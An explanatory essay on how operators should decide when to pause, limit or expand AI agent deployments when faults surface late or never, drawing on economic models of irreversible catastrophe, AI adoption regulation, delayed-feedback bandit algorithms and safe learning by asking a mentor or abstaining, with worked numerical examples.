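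Most operators have a monitor, not an investigation that is certain to give the right answer. Let q be the probability that overseers find an existing fault during the quarter. If they report nothing, the firm extends the agent, so waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × (1 − q) × 30 = 2 + 6q.

This exceeds 4 only if q is above one third. If nobody is likely to find the fault during a pause, the pause costs the firm as much as a well-monitored one but gives it less reason to believe the agent is sound.

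The prospect of learning more doesn't always favour caution. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that this prospect leads decision-makers to commit less now in more cases than economists had recognised, but not when they are very unwilling to accept a lower benefit in one period in exchange for a higher one in another.

### Expansion with delayed consequences

In the example, the firm learns nothing from extending the agent, and waiting is safe. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) considers a planner who expands step by step and may already have gone too far. The planner controls a stock, such as the number of infected people or the total carbon dioxide emitted so far. Exceeding an unknown threshold triggers a catastrophe, which occurs after a random delay with a constant hazard. The planner learns that the stock has passed the threshold only when the catastrophe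 occurs.

A skater on thin ice illustrates the model. After the first crack, the skater can still turn back, and the harm when the ice breaks depends on how far the skater is from shore. The planner in the model has to decide whether to turn back without knowing whether the ice has cracked.

Earlier economic models avoided this uncertainty in one of two ways. In some, the catastrophe was certain to come and the problem was how to prepare for it. In others, it struck as soon as the stock passed the threshold, so survival proved that every level reached so far was safe. Neither assumption is justified when there is a delay between crossing the threshold and the catastrophe. Liski and Salanié therefore define the legacy of the past, π, as the probability that past steps have triggered a catastrophe, given that none has occurred yet.

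Take a single past step that had a 0.2 probability of triggering a catastrophe, with a mean delay of 60 days. After t quiet days, the legacy is

π = 0.2·exp(−t/60) / [0.8 + 0.2·exp(−t/60)].

The legacy is the probability that the step triggered a catastrophe that has not yet happened, divided by the sum of that probability and the probability that the step was harmless. It falls from 0.2 to about 0.084 after 60 days with no reports and about 0.012 after 180.

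The dates of past steps matter as well as their number. Suppose the planner took one such step 60 days ago and takes another today, which has a 0.2 chance of triggering a catastrophe if the first did not. The legacy is now 0.27. If the planner had taken both steps 60 days ago, it would be 0.17. In general, let F be the prior distribution of the threshold S, M the highest level reached so far, T(S) the date on which the stock passed S, and κ the hazard of the delay. Then

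π = J / [1 − F(M) + J], where J = ∫ exp(−κ(t − T(S))) dF(S) over all S below M.

Each level the planner has tried contributes to J, and its contribution shrinks with every quiet day since the stock first passed it.

### When to press on and when to retreat

Liski and Salanié derive the best policy from two hypothetical targets. The damage target, Q_D, is the level the planner should aim for if a catastrophe is certainly on its way. The experimentation target, Q_E, is the level at which the planner should stop expanding if nothing has been triggered so far.

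Let φ(Q) be the net gain from a slightly higher stock, leaving catastrophes aside. Let D(Q) be the loss from a catastrophe that occurs at stock Q, D′(Q) the increase in that loss per extra unit of stock, and h(Q) the chance per unit that further expansion crosses the threshold, given that the stock has not crossed it yet. With a discount rate ρ, the factor κ/(κ + ρ) reduces the loss because it comes later. The targets satisfy

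- φ(Q_E) = [κ/(κ + ρ)] · h(Q_E)·D(Q_E),
- φ(Q_D) = [κ/(κ + ρ)] · D′(Q_D).

At Q_E, the planner worries about triggering a catastrophe. At Q_D, that has already happened, and the worry is making it worse. When the legacy is between 0 and 1, both matter, and the condition for stopping an expansion weights them by the legacy:

φ(Q) = [κ/(κ + ρ)] · [(1 − π)·h(Q)·D(Q) + π·D′(Q)].

Suppose that, after discounting, another step causes an average loss of 3 if nothing has been triggered and 1 if a catastrophe is already coming. If the legacy (the probability that a catastrophe is already coming) is 0.084, the expected loss is 2.83, which exceeds the benefit of a step worth 2.5. If the legacy is 0.5, the expected loss falls to 2, and the same step is worth taking.

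This is the logic of the first theorem, which covers a planner who starts at a low level when Q_E is below Q_D. In that case, holding the stock down does little to limit the damage. The best path never decreases and ends between the two targets, at a higher level when the final legacy is larger. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. If the benefits may soon disappear whatever the planner does, it makes sense to collect them now. In their pandemic simulation, where the two targets are 50 and 110 infections, a planner starting from 32 lets infections rise further when the initial legacy is larger. In a simplified carbon-budget model, they prove that a large enough initial legacy makes it optimal to keep emitting for as long as possible, which is certain to trigger the catastrophe.

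The second theorem applies when Q_D is below Q_E, so that a lower stock would greatly reduce the damage. In this case, a large legacy is a reason to retreat. During the retreat the planner tries no new levels, the legacy falls with each quiet day, and the planner eventually expands again. The stock ends at Q_E if it had never exceeded that level; otherwise it returns to its old maximum and goes no higher. The legacy affects how far and how long the planner retreats, but not the final level. The theorem assumes that the best path stays below both the highest possible threshold and the level the planner would choose if there were no catastrophes.

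The carbon-budget model gives a simple test for retreat when the stock is already above Q_E. Suppose a unit of emissions is worth 1 and adds 4 to the discounted loss if a catastrophe is coming. Retreat is then worthwhile if 4π > 1, which means the legacy π is above 0.25. In the earlier example of two risky steps, the planner should stay put if both were taken 60 days ago (π = 0.17), but should retreat and later return if the second was taken today (π = 0.27).

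Liski and Salanié suggest that different beliefs about the legacy could explain why Sweden was more lenient than Finland and Norway during the Covid-19 pandemic. In their account, the Swedish authorities thought the virus could no longer be contained, while the other two governments hoped to prevent the catastrophe. The theorems support this only partly. In the first theorem, a large legacy justifies leniency, but the optimal policy never reduces infections. In the second, the optimal policy does include lockdowns, but they are strictest for the planner with the largest legacy.

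Their model doesn't describe AI correction, because it has no overseer who might discover that a catastrophe is on its way and cancel it, and retreating only makes the eventual loss smaller. The contrast between the theorems is still useful for an operator who suspects that it may be too late to pause. If the same faulty agent is damaging records in every office, each additional office adds to the loss and a pause limits it. If the agent has already published a confidential file, withdrawing it from other offices won't undo the disclosure. The possibility that it is already too late is an argument for expansion only in cases like the second, and only if the expansion doesn't risk a new loss.

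Going back to an earlier level may also not restore the earlier situation. *The Economics of Tipping Points* (Li, Crépin and Lindahl, 2024) describes hysteresis, in which a system recovers only if conditions return beyond the point at which it tipped. Similarly, a firm that cuts an agent back from fifty offices to ten might no longer have the staff it had when the agent first reached ten.

### When the loss is also silent

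In Liski and Salanié's model, every triggered catastrophe eventually becomes visible, so a long enough silence is reassuring. Silence may not be as reassuring with AI systems, because some faults may never become visible. The wholesaler's clerk recognised the faulty merges on day 17, three days after the last clean backup had expired, and only because a wrong invoice still existed. If the logs had expired on the same day as the backup and customers had stopped checking their invoices, perhaps nobody would ever have found out.

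To add detection, suppose that a fault is present from the start with probability p. Overseers detect it at a constant hazard λ, and it becomes irreversible at a constant hazard μ. Assume that passing the point of no return produces no signal and ends any chance of detection, and that there are no false alarms. If there is a fault, the probability that overseers report it by day t is the cumulative incidence of detection,

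[λ/(λ + μ)] · [1 − exp(−(λ + μ)t)].

The probability of silence given a fault is one minus this, and it never falls below μ/(λ + μ), the share of faults that become irreversible before anybody detects them. A sound agent is always silent. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a fault after an unlimited period of silence is therefore

p·μ/(λ + μ) / [1 − p + p·μ/(λ + μ)].

With p = 0.2 and λ = μ, the limit is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, so silence lowers the initial probability of 0.2 by less than half, however long it lasts. If detection is three times as fast as irreversibility, the limit is about 0.06.

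The table follows the same suspicion over time when both hazards are 1/60 per day:

| Quiet days | Fault present and still reversible | Fault already irreversible | Any fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 20 | 0.108 | 0.051 | 0.159 |
| 60 | 0.030 | 0.095 | 0.124 |
| 180 | 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

After 60 days without a report, about three quarters of the remaining probability of a fault comes from faults that nobody can correct or detect any more. The chance that a report will ever arrive has fallen to 1.5 percent, so a longer pause has almost no quasi-option value. Expansion may still be unsafe. If a faulty agent would lose the firm 100 per quarter instead of 30, while a sound one still earns 10, expansion pays only when the probability of a fault is below 0.091. If every fault eventually became visible, with a mean delay of 60 days, the firm could expand after about two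 months of silence. But when some faults become permanently undetectable, the probability never falls below 0.11, so the firm could not justify expanding however long the silence lasted.

The firm needs a different kind of evidence, such as an audit that can recognise permanent damage after the fact. If overseers could keep detecting faults at the same hazard after the point of no return, the probability of a fault would follow the single-step formula, falling to 0.084 after 60 days and 0.012 after 180. If late detection were a tenth as fast, the probability would still be 0.09 after 180 days. Keeping old logs and searching them can therefore be worthwhile even when it is too late to prevent the original loss, because the results can help the firm decide whether to expand.

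Silent losses also limit what a pause can achieve in the two-quarter example. The firm should wait only if q, the chance of finding an existing fault in time, is above one third. Under the present assumptions, q can't exceed λ/(λ + μ), so waiting is the wrong choice, however long the quarter lasts, if the detection hazard λ is less than half the irreversibility hazard μ. The undetectable fraction u reduces q further and raises the final suspicion. With u at 0.2 and the two hazards equal for the other faults, the final suspicion rises from 0.11 to 0.13.

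### Adoption when learning takes only time

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the same ideas to the adoption of AI across a whole economy. In its model, each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one whose quality grows faster. The new technology may have seriously harmful uses. If it does, a disaster arrives at a constant hazard, and every sector using the technology then suffers damage in proportion to the technology's quality. Some of those sectors cannot switch back to the old one.

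In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one will ever happen. Their numerical example starts with a probability of 0.2 and assumes that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average. After 20 years without one, the probability falls to 0.084, the same as for the single step after 60 days. However, learning depends only on time, so it would be just as fast if no sector used the technology. They assume this for simplicity and argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

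A sector should switch once the immediate gain from the new technology exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster. This gives a gradual path, with the least dangerous sectors going first. The example assumes that damages range from one to five times a sector's output, that half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back, and that the old technology improves by 2 percent a year. Their formula then implies these shares of sectors using the new technology:

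| Annual growth of the new technology | After 20 years | After 40 years | Full adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 3% | 78% | About 40 years |
| 3.8% | 5% | 30% | Almost 60 years |

Faster growth raises adoption slightly at first, because the new technology overtakes the old one sooner. Later it lowers adoption considerably, because a more capable technology does more damage after a disaster. Also, when output is growing quickly, a short delay sacrifices only a small share of total future output. This result requires damages to exceed the technology's benefits. In sectors where damages are smaller than benefits, faster growth speeds up adoption.

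Private firms adopt the technology too early if they bear only part of the damage. In one simulation, a firm takes account of damages of only 2 when its sector would suffer 4. At the lower growth rate, it adopts after about 29 years, when it should wait about 40. A tax set separately for each sector can correct this. A uniform tax cannot change the order in which sectors adopt, so it works only if the sectors with the highest social damages also have the highest private ones. Where the order is wrong, a rule that bars the most dangerous sectors until a set date can alter it.

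### When faster use brings faster learning

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, disputes the assumption that waiting is informative by itself. In this two-period model, society chooses a rate of adoption x between 0 and 1. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b and, if the technology is harmful, a larger damage d. If the technology is harmful, the first period reveals this with probability x, so society learns nothing without adoption and learns for certain whether the technology is harmful if it adopts fully. Gans calls this "learning by doing", as distinct from "lab learning", in which evidence arrives at a fixed rate regardless of use.

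If adoption is reversible, learning by doing favours faster use. Let p be the prior probability of harm and δ the weight on the second period. Full adoption yields b − pd in the first period. In the second, society continues only if there was no harm, which adds δ(1 − p)b. Adoption is therefore worthwhile when

p ≤ (1 + δ)b / (d + δb).

(The January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but its objective gives a plus.) Without learning, the limit would be b/d. With b = 1, d = 3 and δ = 0.9, learning raises the limit from 0.33 to 0.49. At p = 0.4, society expects to lose 0.2 in the first period but to gain 0.54 from what it can do in the second.

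Irreversibility makes the answer more complicated. Whatever society adopts in the first period, it must keep in the second, even after discovering harm. With the same numbers, the best first-period rates are as follows. In the last column, lab learning reveals half of all harmful technologies in the first period:

| Prior probability of harm | No learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
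|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 1 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a prior of 0.30, a planner who could learn nothing would adopt fully. Learning by doing reduces adoption to 0.59, because a smaller trial may reveal the harm while limiting how much society cannot undo. At 0.35, a planner who could learn nothing would not adopt at all, but a trial is worth the expected loss. This matches Gans's general result that irreversible learning by doing makes optimists more cautious and can make pessimists bolder. In this example, it makes pessimists bolder only for priors between 0.33 and 0.37. The range is several times as wide when adoption is reversible.

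Lab learning is never a reason for faster use. It leaves the first-period decision unchanged when adoption is reversible, and can only delay adoption when it is irreversible. This agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman, who acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn but leave such experimentation to future work. The two models differ mainly in where evidence comes from.

Evidence about an AI system's faults can come from laboratory tests or from its use. A laboratory can test, for example, whether an agent deletes files it shouldn't. Gans argues that such tests reveal direct effects but may miss how people's behaviour changes once a system is in general use, as when students adapt to a tool that writes essays. An operator who expects such changes to cause problems has a reason to run a limited trial, as long as stopping the trial would restore the earlier situation.

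A restricted trial can provide some evidence from use before general release. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a restricted trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. In their model, taxes on expected harm don't achieve the best outcome, because developers' beliefs about the risks differ and the regulator cannot observe those beliefs.

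Gans's argument for faster use also assumes that use reveals harm before the next decision. Suppose that even full adoption reveals only half of all harmful technologies in time, because the other half do silent and irreversible damage. The planner continues after silence, and the expected value of full adoption becomes

b − pd + δ[(1 − p/2)b − (p/2)d].

With the same numbers, the highest prior probability of harm at which adoption is worthwhile falls from 0.49 to 0.40, even though the planner can still withdraw the technology whenever someone reports harm. As detection gets worse, this limit approaches 0.33, its value without learning. At that point, wider use exposes more people to the damage without helping the planner learn about it. Gans and the other economists here also treat harm as a single unknown about one technology, whereas an operator with many separate systems has to learn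 about faults that may differ between systems.

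## Learning from many deployments when feedback is late

An operator with several AI systems can learn which is the most reliable only by using them, so each choice affects both the current results and what the operator knows when making later choices. Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds, and they call each option an arm.

Suppose a firm has 100 jobs a day and can give each one to system A or system B. A completes 95 percent of its jobs without a fault and B 90 percent, but the firm doesn't know this. Regret is the expected number of extra faults compared with always using the better system. If the firm gives B 400 jobs, its regret is 400 × 0.05 = 20. With good learning methods, regret grows much more slowly than the number of jobs. If feedback arrives without delay, regret after n jobs is about log(n)/gap, leaving out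 constants, where the gap is the difference between the two success rates. For a year's 36,500 jobs, this is 10.5/0.05 = 210, compared with a regret of 1,825 from always using B.

Now let every outcome take 30 days to become visible. The firm then has 3,000 jobs outstanding at any time.

### What the delay costs

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows that a firm can keep using an ordinary learning method when feedback is late. The firm stores outcomes in a separate queue for each system. When the method selects system B, the firm feeds it an outcome from B's queue. If the queue is empty, the firm keeps giving jobs to B until an outcome arrives. It doesn't matter which job the outcome comes from, because all of B's outcomes follow the same distribution.

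The only extra cost is from the jobs B receives while the method is waiting. If G_i is the largest number of system i's outcomes outstanding at once, then

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σ gap_i · E[G_i].

For B, the second term is at most 0.05 × 3,000 = 150 extra faults. This is a one-off addition, so the limit is the same after ten years as after one. Random delays add little. If delays vary but average 3,000 jobs, the bound on the expected maximum over a year is about 3,380.

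The increase in regret from delay is additive only if each system's outcomes keep the same distribution. Joulani and colleagues also consider outcomes that can change arbitrarily over time, so an old outcome can't substitute for a new one. Their method then runs a separate learner for every outstanding job, and each learner sees only a small part of the data. If regret without delay grows like √n, a fixed delay of 3,000 jobs multiplies it by √3,001, or about 55. They did not prove that this increase is unavoidable when the learner sees only the outcome of the option it chose. An operator whose supplier updates the model every month is closer to the case of changing outcomes, because each report describes a version that is no longer in use.

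### "No fault" or "not reported yet"

The queues work only if the firm can tell a good outcome from a missing one. Often it can't, because customers complain about faults but rarely report that everything went well. Online advertisers have the same problem with purchases. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017) describes each advertisement by whether it will lead to a purchase and by the delay before the purchase. The advertiser learns the delay when somebody buys, but it never finds out that a purchase isn't coming.

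This can reverse the ranking of two systems when the delayed feedback is fault reports instead of purchases. Suppose 4 percent of system X's jobs and 6 percent of system Y's are faulty. Reports arrive at a constant hazard, after 10 days on average for X and 90 days for Y. After 30 days of steady use, customers have reported 68 percent of X's faults but only 15 percent of Y's. The firm sees a fault rate of 2.7 percent for X and 0.9 percent for Y, so Y appears more reliable even though more of its jobs are faulty.

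An analyst who knows both delay distributions can divide the observed rates by 0.68 and 0.15 to recover the true rates. Without any such knowledge, the true rates may be impossible to recover. *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays* (Manegueu, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) gives an extreme example. Translated into faults, it compares a system that always fails undetected with one that never fails, and both produce the same records forever. The operator can avoid much of this ambiguity by asking customers to sign off explicitly on every job, so that the absence of a complaint is no longer taken as success.

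### Ignoring the slowest reports

With explicit reports, the firm doesn't need all of them. Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*, make no assumption about how long reports take, and some may never arrive. If the delay is independent of the outcome, their bound is

regret ≤ constant × min over q of [R/q + d(q)].

Here R is the regret without delay, q is a share of the reports, and d(q) is the time by which that share has arrived. The first term is the regret from learning from only a fraction q of the reports. If half the reports arrive in time, the firm needs about twice as many jobs to learn the same amount. The second term is the added regret from waiting for them, and it allows for an extra fault on every job in the meantime. The bound uses the q that gives the lowest total, and the firm doesn't need to know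 that q or the delay distribution.

Suppose reports have the heavy-tailed delays used earlier for detection, with a share 1/(1 + t) still missing after t days. With R at 210 and 100 jobs a day, the two terms are:

| Share of reports, q | Wait in days | R/q | d(q) in jobs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 840 | 33 | 873 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 420 | 100 | 520 |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 233 | 900 | 1,133 |
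| 0.99 | 99 | 212 | 9,900 | 10,112 |

The best choice is near 0.6. The slowest 40 percent of reports could take years without changing the result, because the faster ones give the same picture of the two systems. In the most extreme case Lancewicki and colleagues consider, a report arrives at once with probability p and otherwise never arrives. The bound is then R/p, so losing three quarters of the reports makes the bound four times the ordinary regret.

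These figures show how regret grows, but they are not forecasts. The proven version of the bound multiplies R/q by 325, which for this firm gives far more than 1,825, the maximum number of extra faults it could suffer in a year.

The choice of learning method also matters more when reports are late. UCB (upper confidence bound), a popular method, always picks the system with the highest optimistic estimate. With a fixed delay, it can send thousands of jobs to one system before the first disappointing report arrives, then do the same with the next. Successive elimination rotates through all remaining systems and drops one when the evidence against it is strong enough. To get 100 reports on each of ten systems with a delay of 3,000 jobs, elimination needs about 4,000 jobs, while UCB can need 31,000. In simulations with 20 systems, UCB did better without delay, but elimination did better once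 the delay reached about 200 rounds.

### When faults surface last

Lancewicki and colleagues' first bound assumes that the missing reports are like the ones that have arrived. With AI systems, a customer may approve good work within days, while a subtle fault takes months to appear. Early reports then overrepresent good work, just as incident records can overrepresent quick detections.

Suppose customers have reported all of A's outcomes and all of B's successes, but only a fifth of B's faults. For every 100 of B's jobs, the firm has 90 good reports and 2 bad ones, a success rate of 97.8 percent. Only 8 percent of B's reports are missing, but that is enough to make B look better than A, whose success rate is 95 percent. An ordinary elimination method could then drop A permanently.

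For this case, Lancewicki and colleagues calculate two estimates for each system, one counting all missing reports as successes and the other counting them all as failures. B's range is then 90 to 98 percent, which includes A's 95 percent, so the method eliminates neither system and waits for more reports. In a simulation with three systems, the best system's successes and the others' failures took 5,000 rounds to appear. This method had lower regret than UCB, while ordinary elimination dropped the best system.

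This caution requires a much longer wait. Missing reports widen the range for both systems being compared. If the fraction of reports missing for each system is at most a quarter of the gap, the two ranges together widen by at most half the gap, which leaves the other half for sampling error. The delay term in the bound is therefore d(1 − gap/4), the delay at the fixed quantile 1 − gap/4, up to a factor that depends on the number of systems.

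For A and B, this means waiting for 98.75 percent of reports. With the heavy-tailed delays of the earlier table, that takes 79 days instead of 1.5. If the gap were one percentage point, it would take 399 days. If 2 percent of reports never arrive, the wait never ends and the bound offers no protection.

Some of the extra faults caused by late reports are unavoidable. Lancewicki and colleagues construct cases in which every method has a regret of at least half the gap times d(1 − 2·gap). With a gap of 0.05, d(0.9) is the number of jobs until 90 percent of reports are in, and if that is 3,000, the minimum is 75 extra faults. Lancewicki and colleagues suspect that their upper bound could also be multiplied by the gap, which would reduce the 7,900 jobs of waiting in the 79-day example to 395 extra faults.

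### Heavy tails and shared features

Manegueu and colleagues consider the case where delays may differ between systems and the firm can't tell a missing report from an outcome of zero. To handle this, they assume that delay and outcome are independent, and that for some known α, at most a share m^(−α) of outcomes take longer than m rounds. Their method adds a correction for missing reports to UCB's optimistic estimate, so that the firm doesn't give up too early on a system whose results arrive slowly.

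A smaller α allows a heavier tail. If α is at least 1/2, the delay doesn't change how fast worst-case regret grows with the number of rounds, T. Below 1/2, regret can grow like T^(1−α), and no method can avoid this. With α = 1/4, up to 13 percent of outcomes may still be missing after 3,000 rounds, and there is a problem on which every method has a regret of at least 330 after 36,500 rounds. The tail condition also rules out some ordinary cases, such as a fixed 30-day lag. All outcomes are then missing for the first 3,000 rounds, which no positive α allows.

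*Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour, 2026) considers systems that share features. For example, a firm might choose among hundreds of configurations of one agent, which differ in model size, permissions and amount of review. In a linear bandit, the expected loss of each configuration is a weighted sum of its n known features, and the unknown weights are the same for every configuration. A report on one configuration therefore gives information about all the others.

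| | Arm-dependent tails (2020) | Linear bandit (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between systems | The learner estimates each one separately | Expected loss is linear in known features |
| Delay distributions | Differ by system, with a known limit on the tail | Differ by system, with no limit on the tail in the quantile bound |
| A missing outcome | Looks like a zero | The learner knows it is missing |
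| Delay that depends on the outcome | Excluded | Covered by a separate result |
| Effect of delay | Regret grows faster if α is below 1/2 | Adds a term proportional to the longest mean delay, times √n if delay depends on loss |

If delay is independent of loss, sharing features does not increase the delay term. If bad outcomes can arrive later than good ones, sharing n features multiplies the delay term by √n, which is unavoidable up to logarithmic factors. With nine features, the delay term is three times as large as for separate systems, because missing reports on one configuration also distort the estimates for others.

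Schlisselberg and colleagues also analyse the case in which delay is proportional to loss, so the worst outcomes appear last. When systems are treated separately, the added regret depends only on the mean delay of the best system. In a linear bandit, the added regret can be as large as the longest possible delay, even if the best system's outcomes arrive immediately. Sharing information across similar systems, which normally speeds up learning, therefore helps less when the most serious faults are the slowest to appear.

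### Three thousand jobs before the first report

All these bounds assume that a single outcome can do only limited damage, so a learner can make up for early mistakes. They do not show that the operator will survive long enough to benefit.

Suppose each of the firm's jobs has an independent chance of 1 in 10,000 of causing an irreversible loss that ends the business. At 100 jobs a day and with a 30-day lag, 3,000 jobs precede the first feedback. The probability of at least one such loss is

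1 − 0.9999^3,000 ≈ 0.26.

This risk barely affects regret. If the loss counts as one fault, it adds an average of 0.3 faults over 3,000 jobs, compared with up to 150 from the delay. If A and B are equally likely to cause the loss, it adds nothing to regret, because regret compares the firm's choices with the best system available. The firm could count the loss as a million faults, but the bounds would then grow roughly in proportion and would no longer be useful.

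As with many copies of one agent, this figure depends on losses being independent across jobs. If a single shared defect causes every loss, the figure could be as low as 0.01 percent, but then all 3,000 jobs would fail together.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, explain why a falling average risk is not enough. Suppose a learner improves so that its t-th job has a probability of 1/(100√t) of ending in catastrophe. Its average risk per job tends to zero, but after 10,000 jobs it has only about a 14 percent chance of having avoided catastrophe, and after a million jobs practically none. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total added probability of catastrophe to approach zero as the planned number of jobs grows.

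Even if the first 3,000 reports were all clean, the firm could rule out with 95 percent confidence only risks above about 1 in 1,000 per job, ten times the actual risk. To rule out risks above 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 clean jobs.

### Limits on outstanding jobs and staged release

The firm can reduce its exposure by limiting how many jobs are outstanding at once. If each job has a probability p of causing the loss and the firm accepts a total probability of at most ε before the first feedback, Bouke's formula for an attempt budget reduces to ln(1 − ε)/ln(1 − p). With p at 1 in 10,000 and a 30-day lag:

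| Accepted chance of a loss before feedback | Most jobs outstanding | Jobs per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 3 |
| 5% | 512 | 17 |
| 10% | 1,053 | 35 |

A limit also reduces the ordinary regret from delay, which in Joulani and colleagues' bound depends on the number of outstanding outcomes. With 300 outstanding instead of 3,000, the added regret for B falls from 150 to 15. The firm must then leave the other jobs undone or find another way to do them, and the formula doesn't include any resulting loss.

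A limit by itself mainly postpones the loss. At 3 jobs a day, the chance of an irreversible loss within a year is still about 10 percent. The slower pace helps only if the firm responds to the reports by making the system safer or no longer using it.

In a staged release, the firm runs a small batch, waits for the reports, and starts a larger batch only if they are good. Suppose a defective system causes a repairable fault in 5 percent of jobs and an irreversible loss in 1 of every 1,000, while a sound system rarely causes either. At full speed, the defective system has a 95 percent chance of causing an irreversible loss before the first report. In a first batch of 100 jobs, that chance is 9.5 percent, and the chance of at least one repairable fault that warns the firm is 99 percent. If only half of the faults have been reported by the end of the wait, the chance of a warning is 92 percent.

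The small batch is useful because repairable faults are 50 times as common as irreversible losses. If the defect caused no repairable faults, the first batch would end without any loss 90 percent of the time. The firm would then probably move to a batch of, say, 1,000 jobs, which has a 63 percent chance of an irreversible loss. Staged release therefore protects only weakly against faults whose first visible effect is permanent damage.

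### Asking before acting

An agent that can learn only by trial and error cannot avoid this problem. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) give the example of two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which before trying one, so it cannot guarantee a good result. Plaut and colleagues therefore let the agent ask a mentor, such as a doctor supervising a surgical robot, to show it what to do.

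A mentor can't always prevent catastrophe. The 2024 paper proves that if the agent asks about a shrinking share of cases, its probability of catastrophe can approach 1 even though the mentor would have avoided it. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is slightly dangerous, and advice about one section doesn't help with the others. The agent therefore has to guess in most sections, and the small risks add up.

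The result is much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. It predicts what the mentor would do, based on earlier answers.
2. It looks for a similar earlier case in which the mentor chose that action.
3. If no such case is close enough, it asks and follows the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the predicted action, and it sometimes asks anyway to improve its predictions.

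With this method, the added probability of catastrophe and the share of cases in which the agent asks a question both approach zero as the number of cases grows. The 2025 paper extends the guarantee to agents whose actions permanently change their environment, and shows that their average reward approaches the mentor's. Earlier results of this kind, by Maillard and colleagues (2019) and Kosoy (2019), covered only environments with finitely many states.

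The guarantee has demanding assumptions:

- The mentor answers before the agent acts.
- Advice carries over between similar situations, so that the added danger of using it elsewhere is at most proportional to the distance between them.
- The agent can measure that distance accurately. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.
- The agent observes its situation fully and knows the general class of rules that the mentor's behaviour belongs to.

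Progress can also be very slow. If situations vary along n dimensions, the share of cases that need a question falls like T^(−1/(2n+2)) after T cases, leaving out constants and some other factors. After a million cases, this expression is about 3 percent for one dimension but 53 percent for ten.

The agent in these models never learns from outcomes, so a 30-day lag in fault reports makes no difference. Instead, the mentor has to recognise danger in advance, and the agent is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the mentor. A mentor such as the wholesaler's clerk might have approved every bad merge beforehand.

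Suppose a mentor recognises 90 percent of the jobs that would cause an irreversible loss. If the agent asks about all of those jobs, the chance of a loss in 3,000 jobs falls from 26 percent to 3 percent. If the agent finds only 80 percent of them unfamiliar enough to ask about, the chance falls to 8 percent. Neither reduction requires anybody to detect a fault after the event.

### Abstaining when nobody can help

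Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replace the mentor with the option of doing nothing. For each job, the agent either follows an existing policy or abstains, which always yields zero and teaches it nothing. Following the policy can yield at most 1 but can lose any amount.

If the policy is beneficial in the most familiar situation and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from there, the expected loss at distance x is less than L·x. The agent acts only within a trusted region around the familiar situation, and only where the evidence doesn't show that acting is harmful. If jobs also come independently from a fixed distribution, the agent's average regret tends to zero, although learning becomes much slower as the number of dimensions increases.

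Liaw and Plaut also prove that an agent that always acts on its first job can have infinite expected regret if extremely unfamiliar jobs are common enough to make the average distance infinite. They show that if every job is far from the familiar situation, no method can guarantee low regret, because the agent cannot explore safely. The agent should then abstain every time, which is acceptable if it merges customer records but unsafe if it drives a car on a motorway.

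The agent in this model sees the result of each action immediately. If results arrived late, the trusted region would still limit the damage per job, but losses could add up before the first report. If L is 2 and the agent stays within a distance of 0.1, each job loses less than 0.2 on average, so 3,000 outstanding jobs lose less than 600 on average. An operator with long delays would therefore need to limit both how unfamiliar the jobs are and how many are outstanding.
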